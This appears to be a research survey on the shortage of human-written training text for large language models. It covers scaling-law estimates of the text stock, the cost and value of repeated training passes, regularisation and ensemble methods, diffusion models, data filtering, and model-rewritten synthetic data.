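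Token counts are not strictly comparable either. The tokenizer for Motif 3, a model from August 2026, can merge several words into one token. *Motif 3* (2026) estimates that the model's 12.5 trillion training tokens would be more than 15 trillion with other common tokenizers. A difference of about 20% is too small to matter here.

It isn't clear why the growth stopped. Labs may have found that the next 30 trillion tokens of web text weren't worth the compute, or they may have had better uses for it. DeepSeek kept looking for text, and for V4 it gathered text in more languages and more long documents, such as scientific papers and technical reports. Anyone can now download collections as large as these training sets. Import AI (2025) describes one of 24 trillion tokens from the startup Essential AI, and Oepen, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) have released 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages.

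The main gap in this evidence is closed models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their training sets. They also have more compute than the developers in the table. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares the largest models to container ships that can carry hundreds of trillions of tokens, but it doesn't give a count for any particular model. Epoch AI's window of 2026 to 2032 is therefore still plausible. Its early years now look too early for open models, but nobody outside the labs can tell whether that is also true of closed ones.

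### A text budget for a run of 10^27 FLOP

How much text a closed lab needs depends heavily on how far it overtrains. Suppose it wants to spend 10^27 FLOP on one dense model, about 1,700 times Chinchilla's budget. If it uses r tokens per parameter, then N = D/r. Putting this into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/r, so

D = √(r × C / 6)

With r = 20, this is the square root of 20 × 10^27 / 6, or 5.8 × 10^13 tokens.

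| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Training tokens | Share of the 300 trillion estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 19% |
| 200 | 910 billion | 183 trillion | 61% |
| 2,000 | 290 billion | 577 trillion | 192% |

With compute fixed, training on a hundred times as many tokens per parameter requires a model a tenth of the size and ten times as much text. At 540 tokens per parameter, the run uses 300 trillion tokens, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate. At 2,000, it uses about 580 trillion, nearly twice that estimate but still well within Epoch AI's interval.

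Patel and Han write that labs overtrain frontier models by up to 100 times, which corresponds to the 2,000 tokens per parameter in the bottom row. Several models in the earlier table have similar ratios, but they were trained with far less compute. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that the biggest models tended to be the least overtrained because overtraining them costs so much. For example, Meta used almost 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 but only about 210 for the 70-billion-parameter version. However, a lab that will generate vast numbers of attempts during RL has an extra reason to keep a model small.

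These figures count tokens processed, so a page used four times in training counts four times. If only about 100 trillion different tokens are worth training on, the bottom row requires training on each one almost six times. The calculation assumes a dense model. For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active parameters, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters may not be 20.

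### Data outside the estimate

Epoch AI counted only public text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that messaging apps hold over 1,000 trillion tokens of private text and that closed platforms such as Facebook hold about as much. Adding both would delay full use of the stock by only about a year and a half, and they doubted that labs could use much of this text. People wrote it without expecting anyone to train on it, rival companies hold it, and its quality is probably poor.

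Paying people to write more won't make up the shortfall in text. By one calculation, 10 million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

The team counted each image, and each second of video, as 30 tokens, which put the stock of images at 300 trillion tokens and the stock of video at 1,350 trillion. The figure of 30 is a compromise between one estimate that an image carries about as much information as three tokens and the hundreds of tokens that image models use per image. The totals could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It is also unclear how much a model learns about a subject like contract law from training on video.

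Other omissions make the usable stock smaller. Google's index includes pages that labs may not be permitted to copy. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away, and many news sites and forums now do so or sell access instead. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, found that within a year such restrictions had closed off about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web collection, and more than a quarter of its most actively maintained sources. Labs may still have copies from before the restrictions, so they mainly lose access to new text.

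Another problem with new text is that models now write some of it. Epoch AI excluded machine-written text from its count of human text, but crawlers can't always detect it. In early 2024, OpenAI's models alone were producing about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for all the high-quality text in Common Crawl. Most of this output stays in private chats, and how much reaches the web is unknown. DeepSeek filters out web pages that look mass-produced, because training on them can make a model's output narrower and less realistic. As the share of such pages rises, the web can keep growing without an increase in the supply of new human writing.

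### One internet

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, gave the best-known version of the argument that training data is running out in a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024. He argued that compute keeps growing as chips improve and companies build larger clusters, but data doesn't, because "we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI, said the field had reached "peak data", and concluded that pretraining as people knew it would end.

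The web's text is like fossil fuel in that it built up over decades and labs are using it far faster than anyone replaces it. Unlike burned coal, a page can be used again, and labs can also have models write new text. Sutskever named synthetic data, agents and more compute at the time of use as things that might come next, and he didn't claim that progress would stop. December 2024 was too early a date for the peak, since within months Meta and Alibaba had published models trained on more than twice as much text as Llama 3.

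Villalobos and colleagues estimated that if training sets stayed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could still deliver gains equivalent to about 100 times more compute before the gains levelled off.

The refitted scaling law from the last section suggests that the remaining text may matter less than its volume implies. Limited text adds 0.024 to the loss of a model trained on 33 trillion tokens and 0.011 to the loss of one trained on 300 trillion, so using up the rest of the web would lower the loss by only about 0.013. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula, and small reductions in loss can still matter for difficult tasks.

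How much the scarcity of human text limits pretraining depends on how good the substitutes are. Patel and Han credit data with most of the past gains in their small training runs. They think pretraining progress would stall if synthetic text proved a poor substitute, since "we're not generating more internet", but they say they have no particular reason to expect this.

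## Training runs that reuse a limited body of text

A lab that runs short of new text but not of compute can train a bigger model on the text it has, or train on that text more than once. The Chinchilla formula covers only the first option. If the number of training tokens D stays fixed while the model grows, the size term A/N^α shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches

E + B/D^β

According to the formula, no model trained on D tokens can get below that loss, however large it is. Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted constants give the following floors for about as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3 and for Epoch AI's central estimate of the usable stock of text.

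| Training text | Loss from limited text | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trillion tokens | 0.032 | 1.849 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 0.011 | 1.828 |

Twenty times as much text lowers the loss floor by only 0.02. Labs would also approach either floor very slowly as they made models larger. For a dense model with a trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, limited size adds as much loss as limited text. Cutting the loss from limited size to a tenth would take a model about 750 times larger.

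Both floors are extrapolated far beyond the data, by a factor of 30 in the first row and 600 in the second, because the largest runs used to fit the formula had 500 billion tokens. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted the same formula to newer runs with up to 30 billion fresh tokens. Their constants put the loss from limited text at 0.031 and 0.008, which is close to the table. But their estimate of E is 1.35, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 1.6. Different text and a different tokenizer could explain why it is lower than 1.817, but the interval is about twenty times as wide as the entire loss from limited text at 15 trillion tokens.

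The floor is also wrong in principle, because models can end up below or above it. The formula treats every token as new, but a model that rereads the same text can get below the floor. A model much too large for its text can end up well above it because it overfits, memorising the training text and getting worse at predicting anything else. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) adds a term for overfitting that grows with the model and shrinks as the amount of distinct text increases. Under this law, every body of text has a best model size, and a larger model does worse even with unlimited compute. Bryant and Liu tested the law on images, physics simulations and language by predicting runs held out of the fit, and it had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests.

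### Reading the same text again

Until 2023 most developers of large language models used each token once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find out what repetition costs. The models had between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, and some made as many as 1,500 passes over their text. (Researchers call a full pass an epoch, which has nothing to do with Epoch AI.)

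"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" describes a set of runs that fixed the model size and compute and varied how much of the text was new. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. Loss changes slowly at this scale, so a small difference can correspond to a lot of text. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, removing about a sixth of the text from the single-pass run would raise its loss by a similar amount.

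To describe the whole set of runs, they replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective number of tokens:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of passes after the first. R* is a constant that sets how fast repeated text loses its value, and its fitted value was about 15. For small R, the formula gives nearly U × (1 + R), as if all the text were new. As R grows, the exponential term approaches zero and D′ levels off at U × (1 + R*).

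| Passes over the text | Worth as much as one pass over |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 times the text |
| 4 | 3.7 times |
| 16 | 10.5 times |
| 64 | 15.8 times |
| No limit | 16 times |

Epoch AI's estimate of the text stock depends on results like these.

Muennighoff and colleagues also looked for the lowest loss they could get from 100 million tokens. Their best result was less than half the loss of a compute-optimal single pass, but it took around 7,000 times the compute. They advised labs with spare compute and no new text to put more of that compute into extra passes than into a bigger model. When they tested this with 25 billion tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, a model 27% smaller than the Chinchilla formula recommends did better than one of the recommended size.

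In the formula, effective tokens can level off but never fall, so extra passes never raise the predicted loss. This is a serious gap, because some runs, such as those with 44 passes, got worse partway through training, and the formula underestimates their final loss.

### When more compute makes a model worse

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens at full value and then add a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is

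L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The last term grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its text. In a more flexible version, which fits better, each extra pass does more damage than the one before. The researchers fitted the law to models with up to a billion parameters. They then used each of three laws to choose a model for the same text and compute, and trained those models, which is a much harder test than fitting old runs. These are the results for 500 million unique tokens.

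| Compute | Law that chose the model | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^19 FLOP | Chinchilla | 390 million | 8 | 18.95 |
| 1 × 10^19 FLOP | Muennighoff and colleagues | 550 million | 6 | 18.65 |
| 1 × 10^19 FLOP | Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million | 5 | 18.48 |
| 2 × 10^19 FLOP | Chinchilla | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| 2 × 10^19 FLOP | Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
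| 2 × 10^19 FLOP | Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

A developer who doubled the compute and followed either older law would have got a worse model. Following the new law avoided this because it called for a much larger model and fewer passes over the data, roughly the opposite of the 2023 advice. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to a choice the 2023 team made in its analysis.

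The most careful measurements so far are in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026). Suppose a model reads a billion tokens four times and ends up as good as one that reads 3.1 billion fresh tokens once. The three billion repeated tokens improved the model as much as 2.1 billion fresh ones would have, so each was worth 0.7 of a fresh token. Chai and Xiong calculated this value for models with 23 million to 361 million parameters, using a measured one-pass curve for every model size rather than a fitted law. A token read for the second time was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. After that the value fell, at a rate that depended on the ratio of tokens processed to parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter or fewer, repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, after four or five passes. At 300 tokens per parameter this took about ten passes, so labs that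 overtrain their models can benefit more from repeating data.

Their work also explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether repeated text harms large models more than small ones. The harm depends almost entirely on the number of extra passes through the text divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. If the amount of text is fixed, a larger model has fewer unique tokens per parameter, so the best number of passes falls from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. If the text grows with the model, the best number of passes hardly changes.

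For any fixed text, adding compute also stops helping at some point. Chai and Xiong predict that, with 500 million tokens, a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes would reach the lowest loss. A bigger model or more passes would raise it. The order of reading also affects loss, which was higher when a model read one portion of the text several times in a row before moving on than when the repeats were far apart.

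Qin and colleagues describe the same limits as three regimes. A run is compute-bound if more passes would still lower its loss, data-bound if only new text would help, and model-bound if even new text wouldn't help without a larger model. They estimate that the compute-bound regime shrinks as models grow. By their fitted constants, at 20 unique tokens per parameter, endless repetition helps a model with 14 million parameters as much as adding fresh text about 19 times the size of the original dataset. For a model with 600 million parameters, the figure is about 4 times, and extrapolated to 70 billion parameters, it is only 0.6 times. In that case, a lab with a large model would gain little from a second pass and almost nothing from a fourth.

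That extrapolation is doubtful. Chai and Xiong found no such decline with model size when text and model grew together, and found that repeated tokens were worth more when each parameter had more tokens. They point out that Qin and colleagues infer a token's value by inverting a fitted law to convert loss into a number of tokens. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, an error of a few thousandths in the loss becomes a large error in the number of tokens. Reading the value off measured curves is safer, but those curves stop at 361 million parameters. The 8.7-billion-parameter run from 2023 lost little by making four passes over its text, which is some evidence against a steep decline.

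Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that a shortage of text raises loss more for a large model than for a small one. In the Chinchilla formula the increase is the same for every size, so the floor of 0.032 given at the start of this section may be too low for a very large model trained on 15 trillion tokens.

### Training methods for scarce text

Most of these runs used training settings that developers had chosen for fresh text. A model that trains on each token only once has little chance to memorise, so developers do little to prevent it. The usual precaution is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update. A parameter then stays large only if training keeps reinforcing it, so details that appear in one document are harder to memorise. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual weight decay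 cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, went further and asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens of web text if compute were free. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the number of passes, and the lowest loss they could reach was about 3.75. Then they tuned weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together for each model size. The largest models did best with a weight decay of 3.2, over 30 times the usual setting, and eight passes. With these settings every increase in size lowered the loss, following

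L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. Since the exponent is close to 1, doubling the model roughly halves its distance from 3.43. That number, the asymptote, is their estimate of the best loss that this method could ever reach on this text. They compare methods by their asymptotes because a comparison at any fixed amount of compute would reward methods that are merely cheap.

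They then trained several models separately, with different random starting values and a different order of text, and averaged their predictions to form an ensemble. Each model learns somewhat different patterns, so the average is better than any one of them. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the limit a single model approaches as its size grows. Models that overfitted a little made better ensembles, so the best settings used about twice as many passes over the text and half the weight decay as the best settings for a single model.

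To estimate the limit of the loss as the number and size of models grow, they fitted a curve to loss against the number of members at each model size and took its asymptote. They then fitted a second curve to those asymptotes against model size. The last column below shows how much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Text needed by the standard recipe |
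|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe at its best | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, estimated limit | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles, estimated limit | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

These limits are estimated from very little data. The first curve fits three constants to only four model sizes, although the result changed by no more than 0.02 when the team repeated the runs with other random seeds. The models the team trained are better evidence. A single 1.4-billion-parameter model performed as well as if it had 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five performed as well as if it had 3.75 times as much. The advantage held at every amount of text they tried, up to 1.6 billion tokens.

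An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members, but Kim and colleagues used distillation to get most of the benefit from one small model. They had the ensemble generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original, which kept 83% of the improvement. Even when the teacher was a single 300-million-parameter model, a new model of the same size outperformed it.

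They also tried the methods on an existing model, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, which they trained further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for a model trained on the full 73 billion with the original settings. The ensemble scored ten points higher than an ordinary run on the same 4 billion tokens, but about four of those points came from using a smaller batch size (the amount of text the model processes between updates) than the original settings. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) also reports that smaller batches can give a lower loss when text repeats, even if the run has a fixed deadline.

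### Diffusion models and the case for random masking

Ordinary language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict text from left to right. To train a masked diffusion model, the training program hides a random share of the tokens in each passage, from almost none to all of them, and the model predicts the hidden tokens from the rest. To generate text, the model starts with a fully masked passage and fills it in over several steps. The masks change on every pass through the training data, so the model gets a new prediction task from the same text.

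In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on up to 100 million tokens. The best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes through the data and then overfitted. The best diffusion model reached a lower loss of 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving. From fits to their results, they estimated that repeated text stayed almost as good as new text for about 100 passes with diffusion models, compared with four for autoregressive models. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, also found that diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones when the data was repeated enough, in models with up to 8 billion parameters. In their runs, a diffusion model trained on 500 million unique tokens roughly matched an autoregressive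 model trained on 1.5 billion.

Both groups attribute the result to the number of different prediction tasks each passage provides. A passage of L tokens gives L prefixes to continue in left-to-right training, but it can be masked in 2^L ways. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this explanation by training autoregressive models on shuffled orderings of each passage as well as the normal one. With 16 orderings, the loss came close to that of diffusion models. Hiding some of the input or randomly switching off parts of the network's attention didn't help. Ni and colleagues found that adding noise helped autoregressive models, but diffusion models still did better.

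The weakness in both studies is that the autoregressive models had the ordinary weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues found to be far too low for repeated text. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, trained 0.6-billion-parameter models for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens and averaged their scores on six benchmarks.

| Training method | Average score |
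|---|---|
| Autoregressive, usual settings | 46.8% |
| Autoregressive, with random masking of the input | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Autoregressive, with five times the usual weight decay | 50.0% |
| Autoregressive, with 10% dropout | 51.3% |

Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, here in the layers between the attention layers. Masking the input gave an autoregressive model nearly all of diffusion's advantage, and two old, simple precautions did better than either input masking or diffusion.

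Xu and colleagues got a similar result for loss. With weak weight decay, their 257-million-parameter diffusion model had a loss of 3.60, compared with 3.88 for the autoregressive one. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.48 and the autoregressive one 3.42. The diffusion losses are upper bounds, so the result with strong weight decay is best read as a tie. Most of the reported advantage of diffusion therefore seems to come from comparing it with badly tuned autoregressive models. Diffusion may still improve with its own tuning, since Xu and colleagues used the weight decay they had tuned for autoregressive models.

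Masking does appear to help. When Xu and colleagues trained strongly regularised autoregressive models on masked copies of the text alongside the originals, the loss fell a little further, by as much as they would expect from having 1.3 times as much text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also keeps left-to-right models and trains them on many randomly altered versions of each passage.

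Even without these objections, diffusion would be a poor choice for a frontier lab's main text. Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted a formula for how much compute diffusion needs to overtake autoregressive training. The compute needed grows slightly faster than the square of the amount of text, reaching about 8 × 10^30 FLOP for 15 trillion tokens. That figure is a wild extrapolation. Ni and colleagues, training on 10 billion tokens of Python, also saw diffusion overtake on programming benchmarks at perhaps a seventieth of the compute that the formula gives for a crossover in loss. But a seventieth of 8 × 10^30 FLOP is still far beyond any lab's budget.

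### Clean text many times, or more text with the junk left in

Labs cause part of the shortage themselves by filtering web text heavily. DCLM-Baseline, a well-known filtered collection, keeps only 1% or 2% of the text in Common Crawl. A lab that needs more tokens can train on the filtered text again or restore some of what it discarded.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared training on filtered and unfiltered text, using random samples of Common Crawl. They made five filtered versions of their smallest sample, which had 670 million tokens, keeping between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version for as many passes as helped, then measured the loss on three cleaner collections, including one of educational web pages and one of text written by a language model. With little compute, the unfiltered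 sample gave the worst results. But for models with at least 330 million parameters and enough training, it beat all five filtered versions. For a model with 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of overtaking them all.

Their explanation is that a large model has room to learn the junk separately, so it doesn't interfere with the rest, while a small model has to use the same parameters for both. They tested this by adding junk to the training data. Documents made of random strings did almost no harm to the larger models. Documents with their words in scrambled order even helped, presumably because "France" and "Paris" still appeared close together.

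The smallest filtered version contained only about 14 million tokens, which made the test very unfavourable to filtering. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, and no lab needs to train on those hundreds of times. Mohri and colleagues therefore measured how the crossover moves as the sample grows. For a billion-parameter model, the unfiltered text overtook a moderately filtered version after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Extending the trend to their full pool of 240 trillion tokens, they predict that training on unfiltered text becomes the better choice at about 10^30 FLOP. They put the largest pretraining runs at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast that the largest runs will reach 10^29 by 2030.

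So labs are right to filter for now. But the amount of compute a filter saves depends on the size of the run, and filtering can save none or even increase the compute needed. Some of the progress that people credit to better data may have come from filters that saved a lot of compute at 2023 budgets but will save less at later ones. The size of the text stock also depends on compute, because a large enough model could use more of the web than Epoch AI counted as good enough.

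### How far compute can stand in for fresh text

Repeated text is nearly as good as new for the first few passes, and most labs may not need more passes than that for some years. The 10^27 FLOP run in the previous section, at 200 tokens per parameter, processes 183 trillion tokens. A lab with 100 trillion different tokens worth training on would make fewer than two passes over them. A lab with only 15 trillion would make about twelve, and by the formula that Chai and Xiong fitted, the repeated tokens would be worth a little less than half as much as new ones.

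After that, substituting compute for text takes far more compute. The five-model ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained was worth 3.75 times the text. If each member made the 16 passes that their tuning rule gives, the ensemble used about 11,000 times the compute of one compute-optimal pass over 200 million tokens. Their single 1.4-billion-parameter model used about 1,100 times the compute of that pass. A compute-optimal pass over 15 trillion tokens takes 6.75 × 10^25 FLOP, so a frontier run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP uses only about seven times as much. If pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Kim and colleagues cite, it would be more than five years before labs could repeat the ensemble experiment on 15 trillion tokens.

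With ordinary settings, the limit comes sooner. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, extra compute stopped helping at about 43 times the compute of a single compute-optimal pass. If that ratio held for 15 trillion tokens, the limit would be around 2 × 10^27 FLOP, four or five times the compute of a frontier run. A lab that kept using 15 trillion tokens would then soon need stronger regularisation.

These conclusions assume that results from much smaller experiments carry over to frontier runs. Even the Python runs by Ni and colleagues, among the largest in this section, used about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP each, some 30,000 times less than a frontier run. Most of the newer work uses models with under 2 billion parameters and a few billion tokens at most. The finding that a second pass is nearly as good as fresh text is fairly well supported, because several teams found it with different models and text.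 Nobody has shown that the methods that worked on 200 million tokens can get three or four times the value from the text used to train a trillion-parameter model.

Labs already have thousands of times more compute than they need for one pass over a smaller body of text. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering a large web collection leaves about 100 million tokens in Basque or Punjabi. For languages like these, and for specialised subjects with only a few billion good tokens, a lab today has enough compute to use strong regularisation and ensembles.

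## Experiments with text written by models

A lab that is short of human text can use a model to generate more training text. Patel and Han did not test this, but other groups have, and their results depend heavily on what the model writes and how the researchers measure the benefit.

"Synthetic data" covers three practices. In rewriting, a lab gives a model a web page and asks for the same content in another form. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) gives an example in which a sentence about the origins of the Delphi method becomes a question and an answer. In generation from prompts, the model gets only a topic and writes from what it learned in training. A model called Mixtral generated Cosmopedia, an open collection of about 27 billion tokens of textbooks, blog posts and stories, in this way. In distillation, a developer trains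 a small model on a larger one's outputs to pass on some of its abilities. These practices overlap, because a rewriter that knows more than the model being trained can add some of its own knowledge to the rewrites.

Rewriting is now the most common of these in pretraining. DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, supplied the synthetic text for Trinity Large. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), about 6.5 trillion tokens of it came from rewriting web pages, with another trillion in multiple languages and 800 billion of code. But strong models don't require synthetic pretraining text. Microsoft AI pretrained *MAI-Thinking-1* on 30 trillion tokens of human writing and tried to remove any text that models had written. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 97% on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics contest.

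### What a model can add to text

Information theory seems to rule out any benefit. Let W be the state of the world, X the human text a lab has collected and Y the text a model produces from X. The data processing inequality states that

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Whatever a lab does to its text, the result can't contain more about the world than the original did. If no page gives the boiling point of some compound and nothing else in the text implies it, no amount of rewriting will supply it.

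*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) treats this as an apparent paradox and resolves it by considering learners with limited compute. The number 2,091 determines its prime factors, so a page that lists them as 3, 17 and 41 adds no information in the classical sense, but it still helps a reader who can't factorise. A language model also has limited compute and reads most pages only a few times, so it matters how hard a fact is to extract.

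A model that rewrites text can improve training data without adding new information. It can state facts more clearly, for instance by turning a rambling forum thread into questions and answers. It can also change the mix of text types, such as by adding more conversation. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) estimates that less than 3% of web text is conversational, although most people use language models by chatting with them. Finally, it can write out the steps between a premise and a conclusion, which uses compute to produce more training text. New information has to come from outside the model and the text it rewrites, for example when a lab runs programs a model has written and keeps those that work.

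### Rewrites against ordinary web pages

*BeyondWeb* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model needed 7.7 times fewer tokens to match the benchmark scores of one trained on RedPajama, a lightly filtered web collection. The comparison favors DatologyAI's product because the company made its synthetic text by rewriting carefully selected pages from a better collection. That selection probably explains part of the speed-up. The company's smaller experiments are more useful. Each used a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens. Half of the tokens were always good web text, and the other half varied between experiments.

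| Other half of the training text | Average score on 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The same good web text again | 45.5% |
| Ordinary web text | 45.6% |
| Fresh good web text | 46.2% |
| Continuations of the good text, written by a model | 46.2% |
| Rewrites of ordinary web text | 48.6% |
| Rewrites of the same good web text | 49.2% |
| DatologyAI's full method | 50.4% |

Training on rewrites of text the model already had raised scores by three points more than training on 10 billion new tokens. Rewriting ordinary web text also raised scores by three points, so labs may be able to use some of the pages their filters now discard.

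Scores like these can exaggerate the benefit, because text in the form of questions and answers prepares a model for tests in that form. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens to compare ways of rewriting. A model trained on pages rewritten as tables with a question attached gained almost 19 points on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, but scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, than a model trained on web text.

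Loss on human text is a stricter measure. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Models trained only on rewrites learned no faster than models trained only on web pages. At larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rewrites and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained only on web pages. Textbooks that a model wrote from keywords did worse than the rewrites: training on them alone gave a higher loss than training on web text, and a mixture with one-third textbooks overtook plain web text only after about 20 billion tokens.

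The speed-up of 5 to 10 times has two weaknesses. The web pages were unfiltered, so some of the benefit may be no more than what a good filter would give. The figure also leaves out the cost of the rewriting. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, include that cost in their scaling law. If a share R of the D training tokens comes from a rewriter with N_r parameters, the total compute is

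C = 6ND + 4 × N_r × R × D

A rewriter uses about two operations per parameter to read each source token and another two to write each new one. Kang and colleagues used a rewriter with 7 billion parameters. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on data that is one-third rewrites, training takes 6 billion operations per token and rewriting adds 9.3 billion. Counting this extra compute, a speed-up of 5 to 10 times falls to between 2 and 4 times, unless the lab reuses the rewrites for other models.

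### The best share of synthetic text

Kang and colleagues got their best results from a mix with about 30% rewrites, while Niklaus and colleagues got theirs with between 60% and 80%. Most of this disagreement probably comes from the tests, since Kang's team measured loss on ordinary text and Niklaus's team measured benchmark scores.

Roberts and colleagues found the same pattern within one set of experiments. They measured loss in bits per byte, which allows comparisons between models with different tokenizers. On Paloma, a broad collection of human text, the best share of rewrites rose from under 10% at 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22, partly because rewriting takes less compute relative to training as the trained model grows. They then trained four models on different shares of rewrites, using 10^22 FLOP for each, and the model with 32% had the lowest loss. For question answering, the fitted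 law put the best share at 77% for very large compute budgets. For mathematics and programming, it reached 100%.

No study found much benefit from a very large rewriter. Niklaus and colleagues found that a rewriter with 27 billion parameters generally produced no better training text than one with 1 billion. Kang and colleagues found that a rewriter with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but that one with 70 billion was no better than the one with 8 billion. The prompt mattered far more. With the same small rewriter and the same source pages, average scores ranged from 11.8 for a prompt that extracted facts to 15.3 for one that asked for a mathematical word problem with a worked solution. Plain text from a leading web collection scored 13.8, so a badly chosen prompt can produce worse training text than ordinary web pages.

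### Knowledge from the page or from the rewriter

Some of these gains come from distillation. Roberts and colleagues used SmolLM2, whose training data included specialised collections of mathematics and code, to rewrite pages of general educational text. A model trained only on the rewrites had a loss of 0.53 bits per byte on programming answers, compared with 1.04 for a model trained only on the original pages. Educational pages contain little code, so most of that improvement must have come from SmolLM2's earlier training.

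When the rewriter stays close to its source, it is harder to tell whether a gain comes from better prose or from distillation. *Kimi K2* reports training an early version of the model further on encyclopedia text, then testing it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Ten passes over the original text gave 23.8%, ten passes over a single rewrite gave 27.4%, and one pass over ten different rewrites gave 28.9%. Most of the improvement came with the first rewrite, and variety added the rest. For the final model, each collection was rewritten at most twice.

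The Stanford group that trained ensembles on 200 million tokens returned to the same problem in Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They used Llama 3.1 8B to write up to 32 versions of every page, then trained 300-million-parameter models on the original and rewritten text together. Loss on ordinary web text fell from 3.55 to 3.41, as if they had 1.48 times as much human text. The rewrites came to about 3.7 billion tokens but helped only as much as 96 million new human tokens would have, so it took nearly 40 rewritten tokens to match one human token.

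Joining all the versions of a page into one long document that ended with the original raised the rate to 1.64 times. Splitting each page into pieces and inserting model-written reasoning between them raised it to 1.80. Llama had been trained on far more than 200 million tokens, but the gains were larger for a student model five times the size. They would be expected to shrink if the method only helped students that were much weaker than the rewriter.

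Yu and Xiong tried to avoid adding outside knowledge by using reinforcement learning to train a rewriter that stayed faithful to its source and concentrated on material the current model hadn't yet learned. When models had a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text, the rewrites matched the benefit of 3.4 to 5.2 times as many fresh tokens as plain repetition did. At 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters, models trained on the rewrites outperformed models trained on an equivalent amount of fresh text. Some outside knowledge still got in, because the rewriter started as a finished model, OLMo 2, and its training used other models' judgements of whether rewrites were faithful.

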